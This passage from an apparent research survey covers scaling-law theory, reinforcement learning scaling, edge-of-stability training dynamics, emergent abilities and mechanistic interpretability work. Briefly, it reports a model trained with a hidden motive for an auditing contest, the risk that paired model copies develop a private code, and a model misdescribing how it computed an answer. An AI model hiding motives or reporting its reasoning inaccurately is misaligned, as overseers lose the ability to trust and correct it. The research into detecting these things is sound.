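Both r and u can be measured. For TinyStories, a collection of simple stories, they are 0.88 and 0.325, giving an exponent of 0.185. For a set of Wikipedia articles they are 0.94 and 0.265, giving 0.141. Both predictions agreed with the losses of small language models trained on those texts. Measuring u relied on trained networks, because counting long word sequences directly would take far too much text, but several architectures gave consistent values. The larger doubt is whether the predictions hold at scale, since the useful context in these experiments was a few dozen tokens, while leading models accept more than 100,000.

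If the exponent depends only on the language, changing the training algorithm should not alter it. Ramani and Jain (2026), in *On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws*, found that it did in a simplified regression model. The exponent for model size was about 0.12 with gradient descent and 0.31 with a method that rescales each step according to the geometry of the problem. Doubling the model would remove 8% of the reducible loss with the first method and 19% with the second. Ramani and Jain leave open whether this carries over to large language models. By contrast, *Optimizer-dependent training dynamics converge to the same one-third optimal data scaling* (2026) studied a student model learning from a teacher and found a data exponent of one third with different optimizers. That is within the range of 0.28 to 0.37 from the Chinchilla fits but well above Cagnetta and colleagues'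 values. These studies concern different exponents in different small systems, so their results do not directly contradict each other, but they cannot all provide the general explanation.

Another line of work tries to explain neural scaling laws using older laws of language. *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (2025) starts from the regular way in which word frequencies fall from common words to rare ones and argues step by step to a neural scaling law. It does not explain why the information content of language follows a power law. Neural scaling laws may not depend on language. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) trained models on sequences of adjustable complexity and, as Cagnetta and colleagues report, found power laws even for random walks on graphs, where the data contained no obvious power law.

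### Scaling laws for reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning needs a different curve, because researchers measure its progress by a success rate, which cannot rise above 100%. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used an S-shaped one:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the success rate at the start, A the ceiling, C the computing used, C_mid the amount of computing at which half the gain is reached, and B the steepness of the curve. With made-up values of R₀ = 0.2, A = 0.6, B = 1 and C_mid = 10,000 hours of processor time, the success rate is 0.4 after 10,000 hours, 0.5 after 30,000 and 0.56 after 90,000.

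Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 hours of training an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, and it closely predicted the next 50,000. The curve's ceiling depended on the training recipe. Doing the arithmetic in the network's last layer at higher precision raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61, and some methods that performed better early on had lower ceilings than others. The researchers had no theory that could predict which details would matter.

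Doubling the computing is a modest extrapolation. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) criticizes earlier work for rarely checking its predictions, and tests fitted laws at 10 to 100 times the computing used to fit them. It says that how reinforcement learning scales is still poorly understood, partly because the training data change as the model learns. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested how well fitted curves predicted performance later in training, and found that their reliability varied with the mix of training problems and the subject tested.

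### The edge of stability

A second regularity concerns the shape of the loss around the current weights. Near the bottom of a valley the loss looks roughly like L(x) = ½Sx², where x is the distance from the bottom and S is the curvature. The slope is Sx, so one step of gradient descent with step size η takes x to

x − ηSx = (1 − ηS)x

Every step multiplies the distance by 1 − ηS. The distance shrinks only if this factor is between −1 and 1, so η must be below 2/S. For S = 20 the limit is 0.1. With a step size of 0.09 the factor is −0.8, so x crosses the valley at each step but lands closer to the bottom, and after ten steps 11% of the distance is left. With a step size of 0.11 the factor is −1.2, and after ten steps x is about six times its starting distance away.

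A network has a different curvature in each direction, and the largest is called the sharpness. A cautious engineer would want it to stay well below 2/η, where η is the step size. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (Cohen, Kaur and colleagues, 2021) found that sharpness usually rises during training until it reaches about 2/η and then stays there. With a step size of 0.01, it climbed to 200. The loss then went up and down from step to step but kept falling over longer periods. When the team cut the step size partway through a run, the sharpness began rising again towards the new limit. With extremely small steps, the sharpness of one image network rose from 6.3 to more than 2,200.

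In *Self-Stabilization*, Damian, Nichani and Lee explain why training does not diverge when the sharpness reaches the limit. Their explanation depends on how the curvature changes from place to place. Suppose the loss is ½S(y)x², where x runs across the valley, y runs along it, and S is the sharpness. The slope in the y direction is ½S′(y)x², where S′ is the rate at which the sharpness changes along the valley. This slope is negligible while x is small. Once x swings widely, gradient descent moves y towards places where S is smaller, until the sharpness drops below the limit and the swings die down.

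In *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024) averaged out the swings and derived an equation for the smoothed path of the weights, which follows the slope downhill while keeping the sharpness at or below 2/η. The equation accurately predicted long stretches of training in a variety of networks, though its derivation was informal. In *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability*, Berthier (2026) obtained the same equation as a limit of gradient descent in very steep valleys, but describes the result as a well-supported conjecture because the method is not a rigorous proof.

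It is less clear why the sharpness rises. Simon and colleagues note that theorists have proved that it rises in linear networks but have no quantitative explanation for realistic ones. *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (2026) proposes that each model has a sharpness at which it would settle, and that sharpness rises only when training starts below that level and the learning rate permits the rise.

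The central-flow equation also assumes that every step uses the whole training set, but no language model developer trains this way. The pattern partly holds in practice. Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature*, found rising sharpness in published checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo-2, an open language model. Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, found that most of their runs, on models of up to 787 million parameters, were at the edge, but those with small enough steps or batches were not. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) found that sharpness in two open models of 3 and 8 billion parameters stayed flat while the learning rate was constant and rose steeply once the developers lowered it, as the 2/η rule would suggest. The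 paper also links this extra sharpness to models forgetting more of what they know during later fine-tuning.

### Sudden gains in ability

The loss usually improves smoothly with scale, but scores on particular tasks sometimes do not. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that extrapolating from the smaller models' results could not have predicted it. In one of the paper's examples, versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero on arithmetic problems until about 13 billion parameters, then improved sharply.

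Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of the jumps come from how researchers score the answers. For example, a ten-step problem might earn a point only if every step is right. A model that gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, then solves the problem with probability p¹⁰.

| Chance of getting one step right | Chance of getting all ten right |
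|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 60% | 0.6% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 10.7% |
| 90% | 34.9% |
| 95% | 59.9% |
| 99% | 90.4% |

The left column rises steadily, while the right column stays near zero for a long time and then rises sharply. On a test of 100 such problems, a model at 50% and a model at 60% would each most likely score zero, so the test would not show the progress between them. Schaeffer and colleagues found that more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities in BIG-bench, a large collection of tasks, appeared under just two all-or-nothing scoring rules. When they gave GPT-3 partial credit for nearly correct arithmetic, its scores rose smoothly. They also made image networks appear to gain abilities suddenly by choosing a harsh enough measure.

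This explains many of the curves well, but it does not make the abilities easy to forecast. Someone who needs a correct ten-step calculation gets little from a model that does eight steps correctly, so for that person the jump is real. To predict the jump, a forecaster would have to know in advance which smoother measure to track and how success on the whole task depends on it.

Scoring rules also don't explain every sudden improvement. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) found that models with the same training loss scored about the same, whatever their size. On some tests, scores stayed at chance until the loss fell below a threshold, even under smooth scoring rules. The loss itself can also drop suddenly during training, as it does in the solvable two-layer linear network and in small networks that learn modular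 addition long after memorising their examples.

### From average error to particular abilities

Part of the difficulty is that a rarely used skill has little effect on the average loss. Suppose a skill matters for one token in 100,000, and training raises the probability of the right answer on those tokens from 1% to 90%. The loss on those tokens falls by ln(90), or 4.5, but the average loss falls by only 0.000045. The two Chinchilla fits differ by hundreds of times that amount. A model could therefore gain the skill without visibly changing the curve that developers extrapolate.

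Multiple-choice tests further complicate prediction because a model's score also depends on the probabilities it assigns to wrong answers. Suppose a larger model raises the probability of the correct answer from 30% to 40%. It will choose correctly if the most probable wrong answer has 35%, but not if that answer has risen to 45%. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, showed that forecasters therefore need to predict the probabilities of the specific wrong answers, which they cannot get from the average loss. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reviewed published data on how task scores change with the loss and found a close fit to a simple trend in only 39% of cases.

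The formula puts Chinchilla's loss 0.06 below Gopher's, but the difference in their MMLU scores varied widely by subject. Chinchilla scored 19 points higher than Gopher in human sexuality, the same in machine learning, and lower in college mathematics, where it got 32% to Gopher's 37%. The mathematics result may be due to chance, since that part of the test has only 100 questions and guessing gives 25%. Still, DeepMind could not have used the formula to predict which subjects would improve most.

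Reinforcement learning makes such forecasts even harder. Cheng and colleagues trained two open models, Qwen3-14B and Gemma-3-12B, on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both got better at mathematics, but on many other tasks one improved while the other got worse. Even within a single task, whether training helped can depend on how many attempts the testers allow. In mathematics, training usually raised the success rate on one attempt but reduced the share of problems a model could solve at least once in 1,024 attempts. On a puzzle called BoxNet, the trained Qwen model improved on both measures, from 3.8% to 9.9% with one attempt and from 34% to 51% with 1,024.

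Forecasts of ability are most reliable when the new problems closely resemble the training problems, as in Khatri and colleagues' mathematics runs. Official reviews that call new abilities hard to predict are right about particular abilities, but a developer can estimate a large model's average error, or loss, before paying to train it. The developer still has to test the finished model to find out what it can do.

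## Experiments that take trained networks apart

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability have explained nearly everything about one small network that does arithmetic and can follow parts of the computation behind individual answers from commercial models.

Most of the networks in this research are transformers, the design behind today's language models. A transformer turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a series of layers, each of which adds to the numbers. Researchers call the running total the residual stream. Attention layers move information from one token's list to another's. MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers, which contain the neurons, process each token's list separately. The network then converts the last token's list into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a higher score means a higher probability.

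### Reading activations and changing them

The simplest experiment uses a probe. To test whether a network registers that a sentence is in the past tense, a researcher runs it on a few thousand labelled sentences, records the activations h at one layer, and fits weights w and a constant b so that w·h + b is positive for past-tense sentences and negative for the rest. If the probe also classifies new sentences correctly, the layer contains information about tense. Barez and colleagues describe a boom in this work between 2016 and 2019, when researchers catalogued the information in activations, much of it about grammar.

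A probe can succeed on information that the network never uses, so it takes an intervention to find out which activations matter. Suppose two activations, h₁ and h₂, both equal 1 for past-tense sentences and 0 for others, and the next layer computes 3h₁ + 0h₂. A probe trained on h₂ alone would be right every time, but setting h₂ to zero would not change the result. Setting h₁ to zero would cut the result for a past-tense sentence from 3 to 0.

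Researchers can intervene on a network's activations in several ways. Ablation replaces an activation with zero or with its average. Patching replaces it with the value from a run on a different input, and steering adds a chosen pattern to it. If a behaviour disappears when researchers ablate a component, the behaviour probably depends on that component. A much more demanding test is to ablate everything else and check whether the component is enough by itself.

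### A network that adds on a clock

The best-understood case passed both tests. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113, that is, to give the remainder after dividing their sum by 113. Going by its dimensions, the network has about 227,000 parameters.

Hours on a clock add modulo 12, so five hours after 9 o'clock is 2 o'clock. Adding angles gives the same answer. Each hour is 30 degrees, so 9 is at 270 degrees and 5 is at 150. Together they make 420 degrees, which is one full turn plus 60, and 60 degrees is 2 o'clock.

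The network does something similar, but it stores each number as a point on a circle, given by a cosine and a sine. To add the angles it has to combine these values using the standard trigonometric identities:

cos(270° + 150°) = cos 270° cos 150° − sin 270° sin 150° = 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5

sin(270° + 150°) = sin 270° cos 150° + cos 270° sin 150° = (−1) × (−0.87) + 0 × 0.5 = 0.87

The point (0.5, 0.87) is at 60 degrees. The last step gives every possible answer c the score cos(420° − 30°c). The score is 1 for c = 2, 0.87 for the neighbouring hours 1 and 3, and −1 for the opposite hour, 8.

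With 113 positions on the circle, the runner-up would be almost level with the right answer. The network avoids this by using five circles at once. On circle k, adding 1 to a number moves it k steps round, and this network used k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. On circle 14, an answer that is 8 too high scores 0.998, barely less than the correct answer's 1. On circle 35 the same wrong answer scores −0.99. The network adds up the scores, and only the correct answer does well on all five circles:

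score(c) = Σ αₖ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

Here a and b are the numbers to add and αₖ is the weight given to circle k.

Nanda and colleagues found the circles with a Fourier transform, which splits a pattern into waves of different frequencies. The network's representation of the numbers from 0 to 112 made substantial use of only six of the 56 possible frequencies, and later layers used five of those. The formula above accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's scores. When the researchers replaced the scores with the formula's values, the test loss fell from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸, so the part of the scores that the formula left out had been making the network's predictions slightly worse.

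They also removed parts of the network's computation and measured the loss. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores raised the loss significantly, while removing everything except the five lowered it by 70%. The five circles correspond to ten directions in the neurons' activations, a cosine and a sine for each circle. Removing those ten directions raised the loss to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 for guessing at random among 113 answers. The account is weakest for individual neurons. A simple formula with a single frequency closely matched 433 of the 512 neurons but fitted the other 79 less well.

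### Delayed generalisation

The network was trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It soon got all of these right, but it did badly on the other pairs until about 10,000 passes through the training data, when its accuracy on them rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed generalisation "grokking".

Once they knew the mechanism, Nanda and colleagues could track how it formed during training. At each stage, they measured how well the network did with only the five key frequencies, and how well it did on the training pairs without them. For the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised the training pairs. From then until about pass 9,400, it gradually came to depend on the circles, though test performance hardly changed. After that, weight decay, a training rule that steadily shrinks the weights, removed the remaining memorised answers, and the test loss suddenly dropped.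 Without weight decay or another form of regularisation, the networks did not grok.

So at least one sudden gain in ability had a gradual cause. But the researchers needed to examine the finished network to learn which frequencies to track, and they had no general way to predict when such a gain would occur.

### A circuit that copies

Language models contain circuits too. One of the simplest, the induction head, continues a pattern that has already occurred in the text. If "Ms Okafor" appears in a passage and "Ms" appears again later, an induction head raises the probability that the next word is "Okafor".

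*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) illustrates the circuit in a two-layer transformer. The circuit needs two attention heads, the parts of an attention layer that determine where to fetch information from. A head in the first layer records in each token's list which token came just before it, so the list for "Okafor" shows that "Ms" preceded it. At the second "Ms", a head in the next layer finds the token that followed the earlier "Ms", which is "Okafor", and copies it into the prediction. A one-layer model cannot do it this way, because the second head depends on what the first one wrote.

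### Why one neuron responds to many things

Many neurons look polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. The best-known example is a neuron in an image network that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. If every neuron stood for one recognisable thing, researchers could explain a network by labelling its neurons and following the connections.

The leading explanation has been superposition. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, define it as representing more features than there are neurons, by giving each feature its own overlapping combination of neurons. Their example is a toy model that squeezes a list of features x into a smaller number of activations h and then tries to recover the original:

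h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

With b = 0, two neurons can store three features if the features are assigned directions 120 degrees apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). If only the second feature is present, the activations are (−0.5, 0.87), and their dot products with the three directions are −0.5, 1 and −0.5. ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, which leaves 0, 1 and 0, exactly matching the input. The first neuron responds to all three features.

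This fails when features occur together. If the first two are both present, the same calculation gives 0.5, 0.5 and 0, so both appear at half strength. Such errors are uncommon if features are rare. Three independent features that each occur in 1% of inputs overlap in only about 1% of the inputs that contain any of them. Large networks also have room for far more features, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of neurons.

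### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder tries to undo superposition. It is a second, simpler network that rewrites the activations h as a combination of a few features from a long list. In its standard form it computes

f = ReLU(W₁h + b₁)

ĥ = W₂f + b₂

where f holds the strength of each feature, ĥ is the reconstruction, and each column of W₂ is one feature's direction. Researchers train it to minimise

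loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first term penalises bad reconstructions, and the second penalises using many features or using them strongly. The number λ sets the balance between the two.

The toy model shows why the penalty matters. The activations (−0.5, 0.87) equal the second feature's direction, so the strengths (0, 1, 0) reconstruct them perfectly. But the three directions add up to zero, so the strengths (0.5, 1.5, 0.5) do too. The penalty is λ for the first set and 2.5λ for the second, so training moves toward the first, which uses only one feature. The penalty also makes the strength slightly too low. With λ = 0.2, the loss is lowest when the second feature has a strength of 0.9, although its true strength is 1.

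In this example the right directions are given, but a real autoencoder has to learn them. Researchers then work out what each feature stands for, usually from the texts that activate it most. According to Barez and colleagues, researchers were extracting features from models with billions of parameters by mid-2024.

### The dispute over superposition

In October 2026 Cammarata, who had helped establish superposition as the standard explanation for polysemantic neurons, withdrew his support for it. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for the early image network in which he and others had found these neurons. He says the network was hard to interpret because its architecture was flawed and the tools were weak. In a network of the same size, trained on the same data but with ordinary improvements to the design, he found that 99–100%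 of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret.

Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, also estimates that about 90% of the "neuron poles" in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, have one main job. A pole is the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation. He thinks many neurons seem to respond to unrelated things because they come to detect things associated with what they already detect. For example, one that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". He calls all this a working hypothesis and says the percentages depend on what counts as a single job.

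His colleagues Tigges, Kowal and others (2026) tested part of it in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model at every step, and the loss rose by only 2.9%. Using short written descriptions of the neurons, another model could distinguish passages where a neuron fired from random text with 95% accuracy. Shone and Dunlap (2026), working separately at Anthropic, studied both what activates neurons and what neurons add to the output in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

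*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons a model needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest to 21.5% in the largest, but the number it needed for each token rose about twentyfold. Larger models may therefore be harder to explain even if their neurons are easier to label.

Superposition may also occur in one part of a transformer and be rare in another. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like it in the residual stream, where the need to compress is greater, but not in the neurons, where interference would cause too much noise. If so, Cammarata could be right about neurons, and researchers could still need something like a sparse autoencoder for the residual stream.

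### Tracing an answer through a commercial model

Explaining a model's answer requires working out how its features affect one another, as well as listing them. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) tried to do this for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024.

The team traced a replacement model, in which 30 million features take the place of the MLP neurons. *Circuit Tracing*, a companion paper on the method, calls the new component a cross-layer transcoder. While a sparse autoencoder reconstructs a set of activations, a transcoder predicts the neurons' output from their input, so it can replace their computation. Because its predictions are imperfect, the researchers add "error nodes" for each prompt. These supply the difference from the original model, and nobody can interpret them. The researchers also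 copy the original model's attention patterns and hold them fixed.

With those fixed, each feature's input is a sum of contributions from earlier features. In a made-up example, the feature for saying "Austin" might receive 3 from features for Texas, 2 from features for saying a capital city and 0.1 from a feature for commas. An attribution graph draws each contribution as an arrow. The researchers delete the negligible arrows and group related features by hand.

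For the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the graph had a path from Dallas to Texas to Austin. Because the graph describes the replacement model, Lindsey and colleagues tested this path on the real model. When they suppressed the Texas features and switched on the California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". The graph also connected Dallas directly to Austin, so the two-step path was only part of the computation.

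Evidence that the model plans rhymes in advance was more surprising, because it produces one token at a time. The first line of a couplet was "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model wrote the second line, which ended in "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the line ended in "habit" and the words leading up to it changed as well. In 25 other poems, they switched on features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and the next line ended in the chosen word 70% of the time. They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. The transcoder may have missed the rest, or the model may not always plan.

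For 36 + 59, the graph had two parallel routes. One estimated the sum at around 92, and the other worked like a memorised table in which numbers ending in 6 and 9 give a sum ending in 5. Together they gave 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described carrying the one, the method taught in schools. The feature for 6 and 9 was also active in academic references, where the model had to add a journal's volume number to its founding year. When the researchers replaced it with the feature for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998.

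Lindsey and colleagues chose to report their successes. They write that the graphs gave "satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts we've tried", and that even the successes capture only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. Some gaps arise because the graphs treat attention patterns as fixed. When the model gave the opposite of "small", a crucial step changed where the attention heads attended, which the graph could not show. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) later added attention to the graphs. A trained analyst still needed an hour or two to understand a typical graph.

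### Turning activations into text

Two methods published in 2026 skip the graph and produce words. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start with copies of the model they want to study. One copy, the verbalizer, receives an activation h and writes a description z. Another, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to produce the original activation. They train the two together to minimise

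loss = ‖h − R(z)‖²

where R(z) is the reconstruction. The idea is that a description good enough to rebuild the activation must contain much of its information. On a scale where 0 is no better than always guessing the average activation and 1 is perfect, the reconstructions scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

This loss does not require the descriptions to be true or even readable, so the two copies could in principle develop a private code. The team discourages this by first training them on ordinary summaries of text and then penalising the verbalizer for drifting too far. The descriptions read naturally but can include invented details, so the researchers look for recurring themes and check them in other ways.

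They tried the method on the carrot couplet with a much newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. The description at the line break mentioned a rabbit. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", then turned both the original and edited descriptions back into activations. Adding the difference between the two to the model's activations produced the line "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". The edit worked only about half the time, and some of the results were odd, but it shows that the description had captured something the model used.

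The tool has also helped testers find things they did not already know to look for. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a contest in which AI auditors had to discover the hidden motive researchers had trained into a model. Auditors with the tool succeeded only 12–15% of the time without seeing the training data, but auditors using other interpretability tools succeeded less than 3% of the time. The tool also requires a lot of computation, since it generates hundreds of tokens for every activation it describes.

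The other method, the Jacobian lens, takes less compute and gives single words. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues designed it in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) to show which concepts a model is poised to put into words. A Jacobian is a table of rates, each showing how much one number changes when another changes slightly. Here it relates the activations in a middle layer to the model's later output. Averaging it over many token positions gives every word in the vocabulary a direction in that layer. If the activations point strongly in the "spider" direction, the model is more likely to output "spider", although it may never do so.

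The researchers checked this by swapping directions, according to 量子位's *Claude的脑子里，也长出了一块「意识」*, a Chinese news report. They asked Claude how many legs a web-spinning animal has. "Spider" appeared in the lens, although it was in neither the question nor the answer. When they replaced its direction with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Replacing "France" with "China" changed the answers to four questions, about the capital, language, continent and currency. These are strong results for single steps, because one change had the predicted effect on several answers.

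Some token positions give very noisy rates, which spoil the average. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved lens that sorts the activations into clusters, computes a Jacobian for each and mostly discards the bad ones. It was better at finding the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning.

### How far the explanations reach

Researchers have nearly complete explanations only for very small networks, and even those explanations are hard to extend. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) accepts the account of modular addition and builds on it to study other operations with a similar structure. But *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) notes that some modular operations have no known exact algorithm, so it measures how the network's frequencies change instead. *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks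 and Transformers* (2024) finds the theory incomplete for addition too. Researchers understand what the trained network computes better than why training produces that computation.

In open models with up to tens of billions of parameters, researchers can describe many individual neurons and features and predict when they will be active. In commercial models, they have traced some of the steps behind particular answers. Nobody has produced a complete account of any model that people use. Analyzing the 227,000-parameter network took a great deal of manual work, even though it performs only one task with one circuit. A 35-billion-parameter model is about 150,000 times larger and performs a vast number of tasks.

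Two leading teams no longer aim mainly for a complete account of how a network works. Google DeepMind's team announced the change in December 2025 in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Smith and colleagues). The team now works directly on safety problems and measures progress by results. Anthropic's team made a similar move a year later. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) says the team is concentrating on research likely to help with safety within about 18 months. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading what they write may reveal less. Lindsey argues that this makes it more urgent to improve, test and deploy tools that monitor a model's activations directly.

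## Tests of whether the explanations are correct

When researchers report that a feature stands for Texas, or that a model plans its rhymes, they have no known right answer to check the claim against. This makes it hard to know which explanation techniques are improving. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024), the interim forerunner of the *International AI Safety Report*, called techniques for explaining a model's outputs "severely limited". Anthropic acknowledges that its researchers face this problem with its tool for turning activations into text. They don't know what an activation encodes, so they judge a description by how well the activation can be reconstructed from it. Researchers use similar substitute measures for sparse autoencoders. Much of the checking is therefore about whether a good score on a substitute measure means that the explanation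 is right.

### Inventing the features first

One solution is to make up the activations, so that the correct features are known. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, invented 3,200 features and gave each a random direction in a 100-dimensional space. Each feature was active with a probability of 0.00625, so an average of 20 were active at a time. They trained four popular autoencoder designs on the resulting activations and set each to look for the right number of features.

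Three of the designs reproduced about 67% of the variation in the activations, which researchers would usually consider a fairly good result. But one of the three found only 3 of the 3,200 features, even though a learned direction counted as a match if it was within about 37 degrees of the true one. The fourth design, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of features for every input, found 99.9% of the 3,200.

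Some real features are more common than others. When some of the invented features were up to 20,000 times as common as others, TopK found 43% of them and the other designs found 7–9%, although all four reproduced about 71% of the variation. They found the common features and missed nearly all the rare ones, which hardly affect an average score. This is a serious weakness for safety work, because the feature that matters might be active in one conversation in a million.

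The invented data followed the superposition hypothesis exactly, and real activations may not. The failures are more worrying for that reason, because the autoencoders did badly even on data that met their assumptions. TopK's near-perfect score in the easy case is also weak evidence of how well it works on a real model.

### Random controls

On a real model, researchers can at least compare an autoencoder with one that should do much worse. Korznikov and colleagues trained autoencoders on Gemma-2-2B, an open Google model, while keeping part of each one at or near random values. One version had random feature directions that training could not change. In another, the patterns that switch each feature on were random and fixed. A third let the feature directions move by at most 37 degrees from their random starting points.

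| Measure | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstructing the activations | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Predicting a feature's activity from a description | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting known concepts with a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Making targeted edits to the model's knowledge | 0.72 | 0.73 |

These gaps are small, but the partly random versions still had a lot of freedom to learn. A direction that turns by 37 degrees can reach a cosine of 0.6 with a feature that was initially perpendicular to it. The experiment therefore shows, as Korznikov and colleagues also conclude, that these four scores cannot establish that an autoencoder has found the right features. It does not show that autoencoders learn nothing.

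In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) randomised the language model instead of the autoencoder. They took Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, replaced the weights with random numbers of similar size, and trained autoencoders on the activations. Another language model described each feature, then used only that description to judge whether highlighted words in other passages activated the feature. In many settings, features from the random networks scored about as well as those from the trained ones. When the researchers fed a trained model random noise in place of each word, the scores fell almost to chance.

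The descriptions of the random networks may well have been true, because text has patterns and some of them remain after it passes through random weights. A feature that responds only to the word "Tuesday" is easy to describe and score, but it doesn't show what the network learned. Heap and colleagues found that features in random networks tended to respond to one token or a handful, while in trained networks the features of later layers responded to a wider range. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) compared the two kinds of feature directly in the smallest Pythia model and found only a little similarity. Training does seem to produce its own features, but the usual score doesn't distinguish them from the features of random networks.

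### Several answers from one network

If autoencoders discovered the features that a model uses, two of them trained on the same model should find the same list. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders with 131,000 features on one layer of Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, changing only the random starting weights. Only 30% of the features were shared. The same problem appeared in three language models and several designs of autoencoder. Paulo and Belrose suggest treating the features as a useful way to divide up the activations rather than as a complete list of the features the model uses.

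The TopK design recovered the invented features best, but its results depended more on the starting weights than those of an older design. Agreement between runs is reassuring but doesn't prove that the results are right, because two autoencoders can share a bias towards common features.

Circuits have a similar problem, which statisticians call non-identifiability: the evidence fits several explanations equally well. Barez and colleagues give two scores that help to show how it arises. For a part S of a network,

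necessity = 1 − (performance without S) / (original performance)

sufficiency = (performance with only S) / (original performance)

Suppose two neurons both output 1 for past-tense sentences, and the next layer takes the larger of the two values. Removing the first neuron leaves the result at 1, so that neuron's necessity is 0. Keeping only the first neuron also gives 1, so its sufficiency is 1. The second neuron gets the same scores. A researcher who tested only for sufficiency could publish either neuron as the past-tense circuit. Testing the pair together gives 1 on both scores, which shows that the circuit consists of both neurons, but a network with 100 parts has about 10³⁰ possible combinations to test.

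Researchers who agree on a circuit may still disagree about what it computes. For example, a unit whose output is high only when both inputs are high computes "and" if high stands for "true", but "or" if high stands for "false". Méloux and colleagues (2025) worked through all the candidate explanations for very small networks trained on logical functions like these. They found that several circuits reproduced the same behaviour, and that a single circuit could have several interpretations that passed the usual tests.

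Stricter experiments can narrow the choice of explanation. In causal scrubbing, researchers replace an activation with one from a different input that should be equivalent if their explanation is correct. If they think the modular addition network uses only the sum of its two numbers after a certain point, swapping in the later activations from 3 + 9 should leave its answer to 5 + 7 unchanged. A different answer would count against the explanation. According to Barez and colleagues, a circuit typically explains 60–80% of the variation in a behaviour, and few circuits are small, necessary and sufficient at once. The parts of the network left out of the circuit may handle unusual cases, which are often the ones a safety team wants to know about.

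### Whether a simpler method works as well

Even an incomplete explanation could be useful in practice. In 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested this by using sparse autoencoders to detect harmful intent in users' requests, including requests unlike those used to build the detector. Simple linear probes on the raw activations did better than detectors built from autoencoder features. The team published the results as *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* and cut back its research on autoencoders.

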